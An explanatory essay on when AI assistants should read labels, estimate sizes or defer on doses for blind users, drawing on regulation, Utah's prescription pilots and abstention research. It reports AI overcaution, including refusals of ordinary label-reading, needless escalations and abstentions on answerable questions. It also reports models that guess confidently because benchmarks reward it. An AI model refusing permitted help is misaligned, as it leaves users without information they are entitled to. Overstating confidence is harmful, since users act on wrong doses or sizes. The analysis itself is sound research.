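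Until someone accepts responsibility for an AI's medical advice, a referral at least sends the question to a person who is already responsible for the answer. A pharmacist who gives a dangerous dose can lose a licence or face a lawsuit. According to the Utah memorandum, Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, had terms of service under which it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers were lobbying for makers to bear responsibility for such devices, arguing that makers are best placed to evaluate them.

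The case for declining to estimate a size depends on what the user plans to do with the number. It is weaker when the user wants to know whether a cabinet will fit an alcove, since a wrong estimate means returning the cabinet. A blind traveller who asks how far down the next step is faces a much more serious risk.

### When American device rules reach a chatbot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that took its current form on 29 January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

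1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results, guidelines or drug labels.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

An app that tells a patient how much ibuprofen to take fails the third condition, so it cannot use this exemption. CITI Program, a provider of compliance training, calls decision support for patients and caregivers "generally device territory". The app must still meet the definition of a device to be regulated as one, and FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some software that meets it.

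The FDA treats an ordinary photo as a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose. Its definition gives scans, pathology and dermatology as examples, so it is unclear whether a photo of a pill bottle would count.

General chatbots have so far stayed outside these rules. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots did not fall under the FDA's purview, and that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them but none that used generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. Chatbots are probably excluded because the definition depends on what the maker intends, and their makers offer them for almost anything.

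This may change. On 18 August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI in devices. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that the agency proposes to judge risk on two scales. The first is what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own. The second is what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. Reading a Tylenol label aloud would come near the bottom of the first scale, telling someone to "take two more now" would come higher, and renewing a prescription would come near the top. All three could rank high on the second, since even a misread label can lead to an overdose.

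The FDA did not say which of these functions would count as medical devices, and Covington expects formal policy could take months or years. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists.

Some states also regulate AI in professional services such as health care. Since 2024, Utah has required people in regulated occupations to disclose when they use AI with the public, and it set rules for mental health chatbots in 2025. Illinois barred AI from providing therapy in August 2025. California passed a law that October against AI products implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional. A bill introduced in New York's senate in 2025 proposed to go further by making a chatbot's owner liable for advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it.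 The Utah, Illinois and California laws still allow a chatbot to state the dose on a packet.

So the law does not explain a flat refusal to read a label or quote its limit, though it does give developers a reason to be cautious. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". For a company in that position, "ask your pharmacist" is an easy precaution. It protects the company whether or not it helps the user, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

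### Software that renews prescriptions in Utah

Utah has tested the idea that only a human may decide about a medicine. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's trial began in October 2025. Its AI questions patients and renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The state later removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, after doctors and pharmacists on its licensing boards raised concerns about several medicines.

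In the first phase, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in a group of medicines, and the state approves, the AI can send renewals in that group straight to the pharmacist. The AI can never start a new drug or change a dose.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Where the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%, and reviewing doctors called 31% of those escalations "overly cautious". If that share covers all the escalations, the AI sent about 9 in every 100 requests to a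 doctor unnecessarily (0.28 × 0.31 ≈ 0.09).

These results come from a small sample that Doctronic's own doctors judged, and the state has begun an independent review. They also don't show how the AI performs unsupervised, because a doctor was still checking everything. Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the trial only after it had started, and in April 2026 it called for the trial's immediate suspension.

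Utah officials wrote in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for that board, that the system was "generally showing overcaution, which is good". That view is reasonable when a doctor is waiting to take the case, since an unnecessary escalation takes a few minutes of the doctor's time. When a general chatbot declines out of the same caution, the user may not get an answer.

Utah's other trials have similar arrangements. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health's AI, which renews psychiatric medicines, to agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The AI must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. Nolla Health may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams, with two doctors approving every prescription at first. In October 2026 the state added three trials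 that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

Utah's approach therefore contradicts the strict view that software must never decide, but it supports a more modest version. The state lets software decide when the task is narrow, a doctor's name is on the prescription and the company employs someone who can take over.

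### How human interpreters handle the same questions

Blind people have long been able to use Aira to ask about what they can't see. It connects them by phone camera to trained staff it calls visual interpreters. These interpreters have no more access to a caller's medical record than a chatbot does, yet Aira advertises help with prescription labels as an ordinary use of the service. A careful organisation can evidently let someone who isn't a pharmacist read out the words on a bottle.

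The interpreters' job is to describe. With a school assignment, for instance, they can say what a graph looks like but can't interpret it or answer exam questions. Under the same rule, they could read out the dose printed on a medicine label but couldn't say whether the caller should take it.

Aira takes more care with movement than with reading. It treats walking from one place to another as a navigation task if the route is unfamiliar or crowded, or involves decisions at intersections and crosswalks, and it trains interpreters for such tasks. Asking whether a bus has arrived does not count. If the interpreter has not yet had this training, the caller can choose whether to continue. It is less clear whether any interpreter may go beyond describing the traffic and tell a caller that a street is safe to cross.

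Aira also runs an AI that describes photos. A user who doubts a description can send it to a human interpreter through the Aira Verify feature. The AI still answers, and the check that ECRI recommends takes little effort because it is in the same app.

### Where a referral leads

A referral helps only if the user can act on it. Most health questions that Americans ask ChatGPT come outside office hours, when many pharmacies are shut. Asking a pharmacist is usually free, but seeing a doctor may not be. The Utah memorandum cites estimates that about 10% to 25% of American adults have no primary care provider, and says that new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months. ECRI itself expects higher costs and clinic closures to push more people towards chatbots.

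When an assistant declines an urgent question about a dose, referring the user to a poison centre is better than referring them to "your pharmacist". American poison centres run a free phone line day and night, with staff who include pharmacists and nurses. If the assistant names this line, someone with a question about a Tylenol dose at midnight knows whom to call and doesn't have to search for help.

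Blind users can also ask some American pharmacies to attach an electronic tag to a prescription bottle, which a phone app or small reader turns into speech. The words come from the pharmacy's record, so they don't depend on a clear photo. But the user has to arrange the tag in advance, and a packet of Advil from a supermarket won't have one.

A person can read that packet over a video call. According to AIDB, an Alabama institute for deaf and blind people, Aira's interpreters are available at all hours without a reservation, although regular use may require a subscription. Be My Eyes offers sighted volunteers. An interpreter or volunteer can ask the caller to turn the packet round, which solves the problem of a badly aimed photo. Neither can replace a pharmacist in judging whether ibuprofen is safe with apixaban.

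Distances have a different sort of answer, because the measuring tool may be inside the phone. Since 2020 Apple has fitted its more expensive iPhones with lidar, a sensor that times how long light takes to reach a surface and return:

distance = speed of light × travel time ÷ 2

Light that returns after 13.3 nanoseconds has reflected off a surface about 2 m away. Knowing that distance removes the scale ambiguity of an ordinary photo. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an alcove that spans 460 pixels at 2 m is 460 × 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.92 m wide. An error of 2 cm in the distance would change the width by about 0.9 cm, so a 90 cm cabinet would still barely fit.

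Apple's Magnifier app can read out the distance to a door or a person on devices with a depth sensor. The sensor works only over a few metres, and many phones don't have one. A photo sent to a chatbot usually doesn't include this distance, so the assistant has to tell the user that the app exists.

Older electronic aids show why a distance alone isn't enough. Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From White Canes to Edge AI*, a review of navigation technology for blind people, that ultrasonic and infrared devices can report that something is 80 cm ahead but not what it is. A vision-language model is better at identifying objects than measuring distances. It could identify the object and send the user to a sensor for the distance, which would be a much better deferral than "I can't measure from photos".

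### When nobody answers

The main objection to deferral is that a referral with no one at the other end amounts to a refusal. The user still has the bottle, and will probably decide alone. Whether declining protects people then depends on how many of them get through to someone. If everyone who gets through receives a sound answer, declining causes more harm than answering when

share who reach nobody × chance that their own decision is harmful > chance that the assistant's answer is harmful

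Suppose the assistant's answers would be harmful 3% of the time and people's own decisions 10% of the time. Declining then does more harm than answering if more than 30% of users reach nobody else and decide for themselves. If the assistant improves until only 0.5% of its answers are harmful, that limit falls to 5%. These percentages are invented, but in general, the more accurate assistants become, the more reliably a referral has to get users to help for declining to be justified.

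Defenders of deferral can reply that the assistant still lacks the user's kidney results when no pharmacist is available, and that many people who can't reach anyone will wait rather than guess. This is a good reply for painkillers, because waiting until morning with a headache after several doses is uncomfortable but usually safe, while a mistaken "yes" to another dose could be dangerous.

The case for declining is weak when someone has run out of a medicine for epilepsy or diabetes, because going without can itself do serious harm. The Utah memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Only some of those failures come from trouble getting a prescription or an answer, but the figure is a reason not to treat doing nothing until you have seen a doctor as the safe default for every drug.

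A stronger reply is to make the referral more useful. Utah requires companies in its prescribing trials to employ a licensed professional whom pharmacists can reach directly, and patients can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason. A general chatbot has no such staff, but it can name a phone line that is open now and tell the user what information to have ready and which symptoms need prompt attention.

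None of these replies helps a blind person who asks only what the label says. The missing information is printed on the bottle, which the assistant can often read but a pharmacist on the phone cannot see.

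## The case for a best estimate with its uncertainty stated

A sighted person can read the directions on a medicine bottle in a few seconds. Blind users, their organisations and some disability researchers start from this comparison. They argue that an assistant should give the best answer the photo supports, explain how sure it is and why, and leave the decision to the user. On this view, an assistant shouldn't say "I can't measure from photos" when a rough figure is possible and would be enough, though it may still decline some questions.

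### What a refusal takes away

In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) followed 11 blind people for ten days as they used Be My AI, the AI feature of the Be My Eyes app. One woman asked for a sofa's dimensions so she could choose a cover. A man photographed some snow and asked, "If you were to guess, how deep is the snow?" The app avoided guessing, as it usually did with sizes and distances. But the man had already accepted that the answer would be a guess, and "about ankle deep" would have told him which boots to wear. The lack of an estimate may have mattered less to the woman, because choosing a sofa cover requires more exact measurements than the photo could probably provide.

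In its *2024 Resolutions* (2024), the National Federation of the Blind argues that blind people need equal access to what is in documents, images and their surroundings, because so much of the world's information is visual. It asked the US Congress and federal agencies to let AI describe these "without undue restrictions", while protecting the privacy of people in the photos.

Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reports that Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, had early access to the technology. He used it in a hotel bathroom to find out which dispenser held shampoo and how many millilitres each one contained, details a sighted guest would have known at a glance.

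Equal access means giving blind people the information that sighted people get by looking. Sighted people usually read a label exactly, so a blind person can reasonably expect every word of it. But sighted people judge sizes only roughly by eye, so equal access to the alcove's width means a rough estimate, and anything more precise requires a tape measure.

Human help is often less available than a referral implies. The National Federation of the Blind complained that some Walmart stores had begun refusing to guide blind shoppers. It also objected that a federal health programme for veterans' families could not post medicines with audible labels. Blind members who needed those labels had to use a retail pharmacy and pay part of the cost, while sighted members got their medicines by post for free.

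Asking a neighbour to read the bottle also means giving up some privacy, since the neighbour learns what the medicine is. About one in six entries in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues contained sensitive material such as medical or financial details. The researchers argue that developers' safety decisions can create "artificial barriers" to information that blind people would struggle to get privately. The refusals they saw did not protect privacy consistently. The app declined to read one participant's letter but read out another's, including details of his salary.

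### What a rough figure is worth

Supporters of this view also argue that adults are entitled to weigh their own risks. Many blind users already do so carefully. In the ten-day study, some participants trusted the app with food and clothing but preferred a sighted person's help with medicines. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, interviewed 14 visually impaired users of Be My AI, who relied on sounds, their memory of a place, their own judgement and human helpers to deal with its errors.

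A refusal gives these users no information to weigh. A guess presented as fact is no better, because it hides the risk of error. One participant in *Sighted by Default* (2025) complained that an assistant used material from the internet to fill in what it couldn't see clearly, and "doesn't even tell me it can't see clearly".

If an estimate states its uncertainty accurately, a user who is free to ignore it has little to lose by hearing it. Suppose it would cost a buyer £40 to return a cabinet that doesn't fit, and asking a neighbour to measure the alcove would take time and trouble worth £10. Without an estimate, the buyer thinks the cabinet is as likely to fit as not. Buying it without measuring would cost an average of £20 in returns (0.5 × £40), so the buyer asks the neighbour.

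Now suppose the assistant puts the chance of a fit at 95%. Buying at once costs 0.05 × £40 = £2 on average, so the buyer saves £8 by not asking the neighbour. If the assistant puts the chance at 60%, buying at once costs £16 on average, so the buyer asks the neighbour as before and has lost only the time it took to hear the assistant's estimate.

These prices are invented, and the argument fails if the assistant is overconfident. If the cabinet fits only 60% of the time when the assistant puts the chance at 95%, the buyer skips the neighbour and loses £16 on average instead of £10.

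*VIABLE* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge replies to blind users, counts both omission and overconfidence as faults. A reply is at fault if it leaves out critical information that the image shows, states as fact a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, or gives a definite answer from a blurry image. "I can't measure from photos" would probably also be a fault, because it leaves the user not knowing what to do. Irrelevant padding is a fault too, because a blind user has to listen to it, so a caveat should be short.

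### How Be My AI stopped describing faces

In 2023, OpenAI relaxed a refusal to describe faces after blind users objected. It had begun working with Be My Eyes that March on Be My AI, which used GPT-4V, and they tested it with nearly 200 blind and low-vision people. By July, the app had stopped describing faces to Mosen and instead gave him a message that they had been obscured for privacy reasons. OpenAI was worried about laws in places such as Illinois and Europe that require companies to get consent before using people's biometric information. It also feared that the model would make inappropriate judgements about people's gender or emotions. Mosen was disappointed, and felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

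In September the app went from blurring faces to blocking any image that contained one, according to David Redmond, a user who wrote about the dispute for Vision Ireland, a sight-loss charity. Some users had been moved to hear their children described for the first time. Now they could not get a description of even the background in a family photo, and angry arguments broke out in Facebook groups.

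On Monday 18 September, Be My Eyes responded with *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It agreed with users that the app should describe faces, but said that identifying people raised harder legal questions. It warned that it might not be able to restore full descriptions soon. The next morning the company updated its privacy policy, and shortly afterwards the app was describing faces again. Redmond asked the chief executive what had happened, but he would only confirm that the feature was working.

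A week after the statement, OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reported that the company was designing safeguards that would let Be My AI describe people's faces without naming them. OpenAI cited the benefit to blind and low-vision users as its reason, and mentioned the "impassioned comments" that Be My Eyes had received. To protect privacy, the model still refused to identify people more than 98% of the time in OpenAI's internal tests.

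The case for letting users decide is stronger when they ask about their own alcove or painkillers than it was with faces, because nobody else's privacy is at stake. The people in a photo may not have agreed to let an AI describe them, and the app had once given Redmond someone's name without being asked.

The precedent is weaker in other ways. GPT-4V could already describe faces, so removing the block was enough to bring the descriptions back, but removing a block on size estimates would not add a scale to a photo that lacks one. Wrong answers about medicines are also more dangerous than wrong answers about faces. Be My Eyes supported its users who wanted faces described, but at the same time it warned them not to rely on the app to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street.

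### What researchers want assistants to do

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose nine behaviours that make up a "visual assistant" skill. Four of these behaviours directly concern sizes and medicines.

The assistant should describe everything relevant in the image as well as it can and add caveats, instead of leaving out whatever is uncertain. The researchers give the example of a reply that identifies what appears to be a chocolate cake and tells the user to check the nutritional label for allergens. That caveat is odd for a blind user, who may need the assistant to read the label too.

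The assistant should also state how confident it is. In the paper's example, the assistant says it is "moderately confident" that some fruit is ripe and suggests checking the fruit's softness and smell. This works better than the advice about the cake because the user can check both without sight.

If the photo is poor, the assistant should explain how to take a better one. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that when the information users needed was missing or unreadable in their first photo, further photos solved the problem in 66% of cases. Advice such as "hold the camera steady" was often too general to help. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), ChatGPT more usefully asked someone to tilt a chocolate bar away from the light, and it then read the label.

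Finally, the assistant should hand over questions it lacks the expertise to answer. Be My Eyes already lets users switch immediately from the AI to a human volunteer. Xie and colleagues propose streamlining such hand-overs to reduce repetition.

The nine proposals draw on earlier research and on diaries and interviews from 20 people. They reflect what users wanted and what went wrong for them, but the researchers did not test whether such replies lead to better decisions.

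One participant had noticed that the app would not determine emotion, gender or eye colour, and wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats". Her request is especially close to the view in this section, but she was not asking about sizes or doses, and only part of it applies to them.

A best estimate with its uncertainty stated suits a question about size better than one about emotion. An alcove has a definite width, which an assistant can estimate as a range and the user can check with a tape measure, but no measurement can establish what the person in a photo was feeling.

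Giving a best estimate with its uncertainty works less well for a printed dose. If a blurred digit could be a 1 or a 2, a range doesn't help, because the dose is one or the other. The assistant should still point out the doubt by telling the user it can't read the digit, and it should help them take a clearer photo.

### A good reply about the alcove

Suppose the photo shows a British double socket on the back wall of the alcove. The plate around such a socket is about 14.6 cm wide. If it spans 95 pixels and the wall spans 610, the wall is about 610 ÷ 95 × 14.6 = 94 cm wide. An error of three pixels in the width of the plate would put the result anywhere from 91 to 97 cm, and a photo taken slightly from one side could add to the error. A good reply to someone who wants to fit a 90 cm cabinet might be:

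> It will probably fit, but I'd measure before you buy. The alcove looks about 94 cm wide, though it could be anything from 88 to 100 cm. I worked this out from the double socket on the back wall, assuming it's a standard one 14.6 cm across. I'd measure near the floor, between the skirting boards, because that's probably the narrowest part. To check by touch, you can lay three sheets of A4 paper end to end along the floor. They come to 89.1 cm, so you need room for those plus a finger's width.

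The reply starts with the answer, so a user in a hurry can stop listening after the first sentence. It also offers a check that doesn't require sight. If the photo had no socket or other reference object, the assistant should give a wider range, explain why, and ask for another photo with a bank card against the wall.

### A good reply about the bottle

Now suppose that someone photographs a bottle of Tylenol Extra Strength and asks for the directions, but glare hides one number. A good reply might be:

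> The directions for adults are: "Take 2 caplets every 6 hours while symptoms last. Do not take more than [number hidden by glare] caplets in 24 hours." The usual limit for Tylenol Extra Strength is 6, but I can't confirm that from your photo. I may be able to read the number if you take another photo with the phone still and the bottle turned slightly away from the light. I can't tell from a photo whether these directions are safe for you, so it's important to ask a pharmacist first if you have liver disease, take warfarin or have three or more alcoholic drinks a day. Any other acetaminophen you've taken today counts toward the limit.

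The reply separates what the assistant read from what it knows about the product. This addresses the complaint about assistants that silently fill gaps from the internet. It also reduces the harm if the assistant has confused two products with different limits. If the photo shows a prescription bottle, the assistant should leave the gap unfilled, because general knowledge can't supply a number that a doctor chose for that patient.

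The second paragraph separates the label's instructions from personal advice. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues thought Be My AI acted appropriately when it told people who wanted advice about medicines to consult professionals. You can agree with them and still want the assistant to read out the label first.

### Unheard caveats and wrong ranges

Critics of this view object that users may never take in the caveat. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* reports that ChatGPT's live video briefly showed a warning against using it for decisions about health or safety, but screen readers could not read the warning out. A warning is also easy to miss at the end of a long reply. In the ten-day study, the app produced 160 words in a typical diary conversation, against 10 from the user.

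The best response is to include the uncertainty in the answer itself. A range such as "88 to 100 cm" tells the user both the estimate and how uncertain it is, while a separate warning that "AI can make mistakes" is easy to skip. The caveat should also vary with the evidence. If an assistant adds the same warning to its readings of a clear label and a blurred one, the user can't tell which reading to check.

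This does not fully answer the objection, since people can hear a caveat and still ignore it. One participant in the ten-day study, who was new to this kind of app, had no problem trusting AI because of the results she was seeing. Others accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine dials that they could not easily check.

A range can also be wrong, and may then be more misleading than a refusal because it looks careful. Giving the reason for the range can help the user catch the mistake. If the assistant says it used the socket in the alcove for scale, a blind user can feel the socket and may find that it is a single one, with a plate about 8.6 cm wide. The same pixels then give a width of 610 ÷ 95 × 8.6 = 55 cm, and the cabinet cannot fit. Given only the range, the user could not have found the mistake without measuring.

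Giving reasons does much less to catch a misread dose. If the assistant has no sign that anything is wrong, it will sound as sure as if it were right. Asking it to think again is a poor check too. When a man in the ten-day study questioned a price of $699.90 for a dog bed and suggested $69.99, the app gave him the correct price, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had looked at the image again or just agreed with him. He questioned the price because he knew roughly what a dog bed should cost. Someone starting an unfamiliar medicine may not know roughly what the dose should be.

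## The case for deciding by confidence and stakes, and whether models can do it

A wrong dose can do far more harm than a wrong price for a dog bed, and someone at a pharmacy counter needs an assistant's answer less than someone alone at midnight. Because of these differences, the third view rejects any fixed habit of declining or answering. It holds that the assistant should answer whenever an answer is worth more to the user, on average, than no answer. That depends on how likely the answer is to be right, how much harm a wrong one would do, and how the user would manage without one.

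### A rule for when to answer

Suppose a right answer is worth b to the user, a wrong answer costs c, and getting no answer costs a. If the answer has a chance p of being right, then

average value of answering = p × b − (1 − p) × c

Not answering is worth −a, so answering is better when p × b − (1 − p) × c is greater than −a. Moving c to the other side and grouping the terms that contain p gives p × (b + c) > c − a. The assistant should therefore answer when

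p > (c − a) ÷ (b + c)

Only the relative sizes of the three numbers matter, so b can stay at 1 throughout. The other values below are invented to show how the threshold moves.

| Question | b | c | a | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which size of rug suits this floor? | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| What dose should I take? (pharmacist at hand) | 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
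| What dose should I take? (no other source) | 1 | 50 | 10 | 0.78 |

If someone is choosing among a shop's standard rug sizes, a wrong answer means a trip back to the shop, which is about as bad as a right answer is good. Getting no answer is about a fifth as bad, because they only have to find a tape measure. The confidence threshold is therefore (1 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.40, so the assistant should suggest a size even if it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

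A wrong answer about the dose does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good. If the user can ask a pharmacist, the threshold is (50 − 0.5) ÷ 51, or about 0.97, so the assistant may be wrong at most 3 times in 100. If the user has nobody else to ask, the threshold falls to (50 − 10) ÷ 51, or about 0.78.

Setting a at 10 means that going without an answer does a fifth as much harm as a wrong dose, which is why the threshold allows giving a dose with a one in five chance of error, reckless as that sounds. That might be true for someone who is unsure how to restart an epilepsy medicine. Someone with a headache can usually wait until morning, even when every pharmacy is shut, so a stays close to 0.5 and the threshold close to 0.97.

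When a pharmacist is at hand, the threshold hardly depends on the exact value of c. Doubling c to 100 raises it only from 0.97 to 0.985. Without a pharmacist, the same change raises it from 0.78 to 0.89, so a developer would need a better estimate of how bad a wrong dose is.

### What the first two views disagree about

People who favour declining mostly assume that c is large and a is small. If a referral always led to the right answer at no trouble to the user, declining would be worth as much as answering correctly. Then a would equal −b and the threshold would be 1, so the assistant should never answer.

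People who favour a best estimate assume a larger a because they count the wait, the loss of privacy when a neighbour reads the bottle, and the chance that nobody picks up the phone. They also assume a smaller c, because a user who hears a caveat can check before acting. Suppose a caveat led four in five users to catch a wrong dose before taking it. Then c would fall from 50 to about 10, and the threshold with a pharmacist at hand would fall from 0.97 to 0.86. If nobody heeded the caveat, the threshold would stay at 0.97. Much of this disagreement is therefore about facts that researchers can measure.

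The case for equal access is that a blind person should not have to show a need before hearing the words on a bottle. An assistant that decides by confidence and stakes could still withhold a reading that the user would gladly have accepted at their own risk. Letting users say how much a wrong or withheld reading would matter to them would answer part of this complaint. Someone could tell the app once that they have no one nearby to ask, or that they always want the reading together with the doubtful digits. The assistant cannot work out such things from a photo.

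The rule also leaves out replies other than answering and declining. With sizes, an assistant can widen its range until it is confident enough, though a very wide range is less useful. It can also ask for a better photo. Suppose it has a 35% chance of naming the right rug. Answering is worth 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 on average, and declining is worth −0.20. If another photo, with a bank card on the floor, would raise the chance to 80% and the trouble of taking it subtracts 0.10, asking for it is much better than either, at 0.80 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.50.

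### From unreadable characters to questions about photos

The idea is decades older than chatbots. In 1957 C. K. Chow published work on the best way for a machine to recognise characters, and in 1970 on the trade-off between declining to identify a character and misreading it. Researchers now call this selective prediction, or selective answering when it is applied to questions.

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, applied it to questions about images, partly because people with visual impairments often cannot check an answer. They measured coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold for answering generally lowers both.

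Their most accurate model, CLIP-ViL, scored about 70% when it had to answer every question. When the researchers limited its error rate to 1% and used its own probabilities to decide when it should answer, it could answer 6.8% of the questions. With a perfect way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it could have answered 65.7%. The researchers then trained a small second network to predict whether a proposed answer was right, based on the image, the question and the answer itself. Using these predictions raised the share it could answer to 15.6%.

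More accurate models did not always have better confidence estimates. CLIP-ViL was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than ViLBERT, but when each model answered or abstained based on its own probabilities, CLIP-ViL answered slightly fewer questions at the 1% error rate.

Whitehead and colleagues also scored the models in a way that matches the rule above, with b at 1 and a at 0. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, CLIP-ViL averaged 0.48 points per question if it answered everything and 0.55 if the second network could make it abstain. When a wrong answer lost 100 points, it averaged −21.6 if it answered everything and 0.08 with the second network, which let it answer only 11% of the questions. At stakes like those of a dose, that model was useful only because it abstained so often. Today's models are far more accurate, but an assistant with a threshold of 0.97 still has to distinguish a 97%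 chance of being right from a 90% chance, and it takes many test questions to establish that it can.

### Tests that reward a guess

Most tests of AI models discourage them from learning this. Like the simplest training scores, they give no points for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". That sets c and a to zero, so the threshold is zero too.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing invented facts. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore rank above an otherwise identical model that admits doubt, and developers care about rankings. Models can keep guessing even when told not to. When the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told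 it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With b at 1 and a at 0, the rule gives a threshold of exactly t. A target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9 points. Because the target is in the question, the same model can learn to guess freely at rug sizes and be more cautious about doses.

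Kalai and colleagues concede that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because harm varies so much between users and uses. They also treat all errors alike, so a width that's wrong by 2 cm loses as many points as one that's wrong by 2 m. An app's developer could choose better targets than a general benchmark can, because they know whether people use the app to buy furniture or sort pills.

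Human raters can add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their preferences learn to sound sure. This could be true even if raters also taught GPT-4V to refuse measurements, because raters who cannot check an answer may reward confidence on one kind of question and caution on another.

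### Hidden objects and misleading views

A rule based on confidence works only if the model's confidence falls when evidence is missing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, tested this with SpatialUncertain, a set of computer-generated rooms in which they controlled what was in the camera's view. They included "Cannot determine" as an option for every question and instructed the model to choose it if the image lacked enough evidence.

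In one half of the test, the researchers placed a large object, such as a cabinet, between the camera and the target object. They measured how much of the target remained visible and counted it as fully hidden if that was under 5%. The model then answered questions about whether the target was visible, where it was, whether it was nearer than another object, or which of the two was bigger. When an object was partly hidden, human reviewers kept only the questions they could still answer from the image.

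The table gives results for five of the eight models, in percent. The last column shows the share of each model's abstentions that were on questions with no answer.

| Model | Right on answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions | Abstentions that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 63.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2 | 8.4 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 21.1 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
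| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3 | 51.4 | 61.8 |

GPT-4o declined most of the unanswerable questions, but more than half of its abstentions were on questions it could have answered. GPT-5-mini had the opposite fault and hardly ever declined. Zhang and colleagues see a trade-off between caution and accuracy. The table only partly supports this, because Gemini 3.0 Flash beat GPT-5.4 in every column, so some models are better than others at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

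Models abstained slightly more often as less of the object was visible, but some rarely abstained even when less than 5% of it was showing. They did well when asked whether an object, such as a chair, was visible, but they would still estimate its size when it was hidden.

The researchers then tried a more cautious prompt, which made the model check whether the evidence was sufficient and whether the viewpoint could mislead before it answered. GPT-5-mini's correct abstentions rose from 8.4% to 30.4% of unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. Since 22% of the questions were unanswerable, the prompt added about 5 correct abstentions per 100 questions and removed about 9 right answers. If the lost answers became abstentions, and abstaining did no harm, the change was worthwhile only where a wrong answer did nearly twice as much harm as a right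 one did good, which would be true of medicine doses but not of rug sizes.

The other half of the test used misleading views in which nothing was hidden. The researchers took pairs of similar objects, such as two chairs or two paintings, and moved the camera towards one of them. The nearer object could then look bigger than one that was the same size or larger. GPT-5.4 followed the misleading appearance 61.1% of the time and abstained 16.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on only 4.8% of these views, although it had declined about half of the unanswerable questions about hidden objects, so its caution about one kind of bad evidence did not carry over to the other.

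The same thing happened with real photos. Zhang and colleagues collected 35 pairs of household objects, each photographed from two positions, and asked which object was bigger. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself on 30 of the pairs, each time choosing whichever object looked larger in the photo.

### Training to abstain, and a second photo

Extra training helped more than the cautious prompt. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on examples of both kinds of bad evidence and tested it on rooms it had not seen. Its correct abstentions about hidden objects rose from 69.3% to 94.7%, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 53.1% to 74.6%.

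With misleading views, the training mostly taught the model to abstain. It never followed the false appearance after training, but it declined 86.2% of these questions and got only 13.8% right. That is still an improvement, because before training it followed the false appearance 58.6% of the time and was right 3.4% of the time. However, the new rooms came from the same software as the training rooms, and the model may have learned to recognise that software's lopsided views. It is less certain whether the model would be as cautious about a photo of someone's kitchen.

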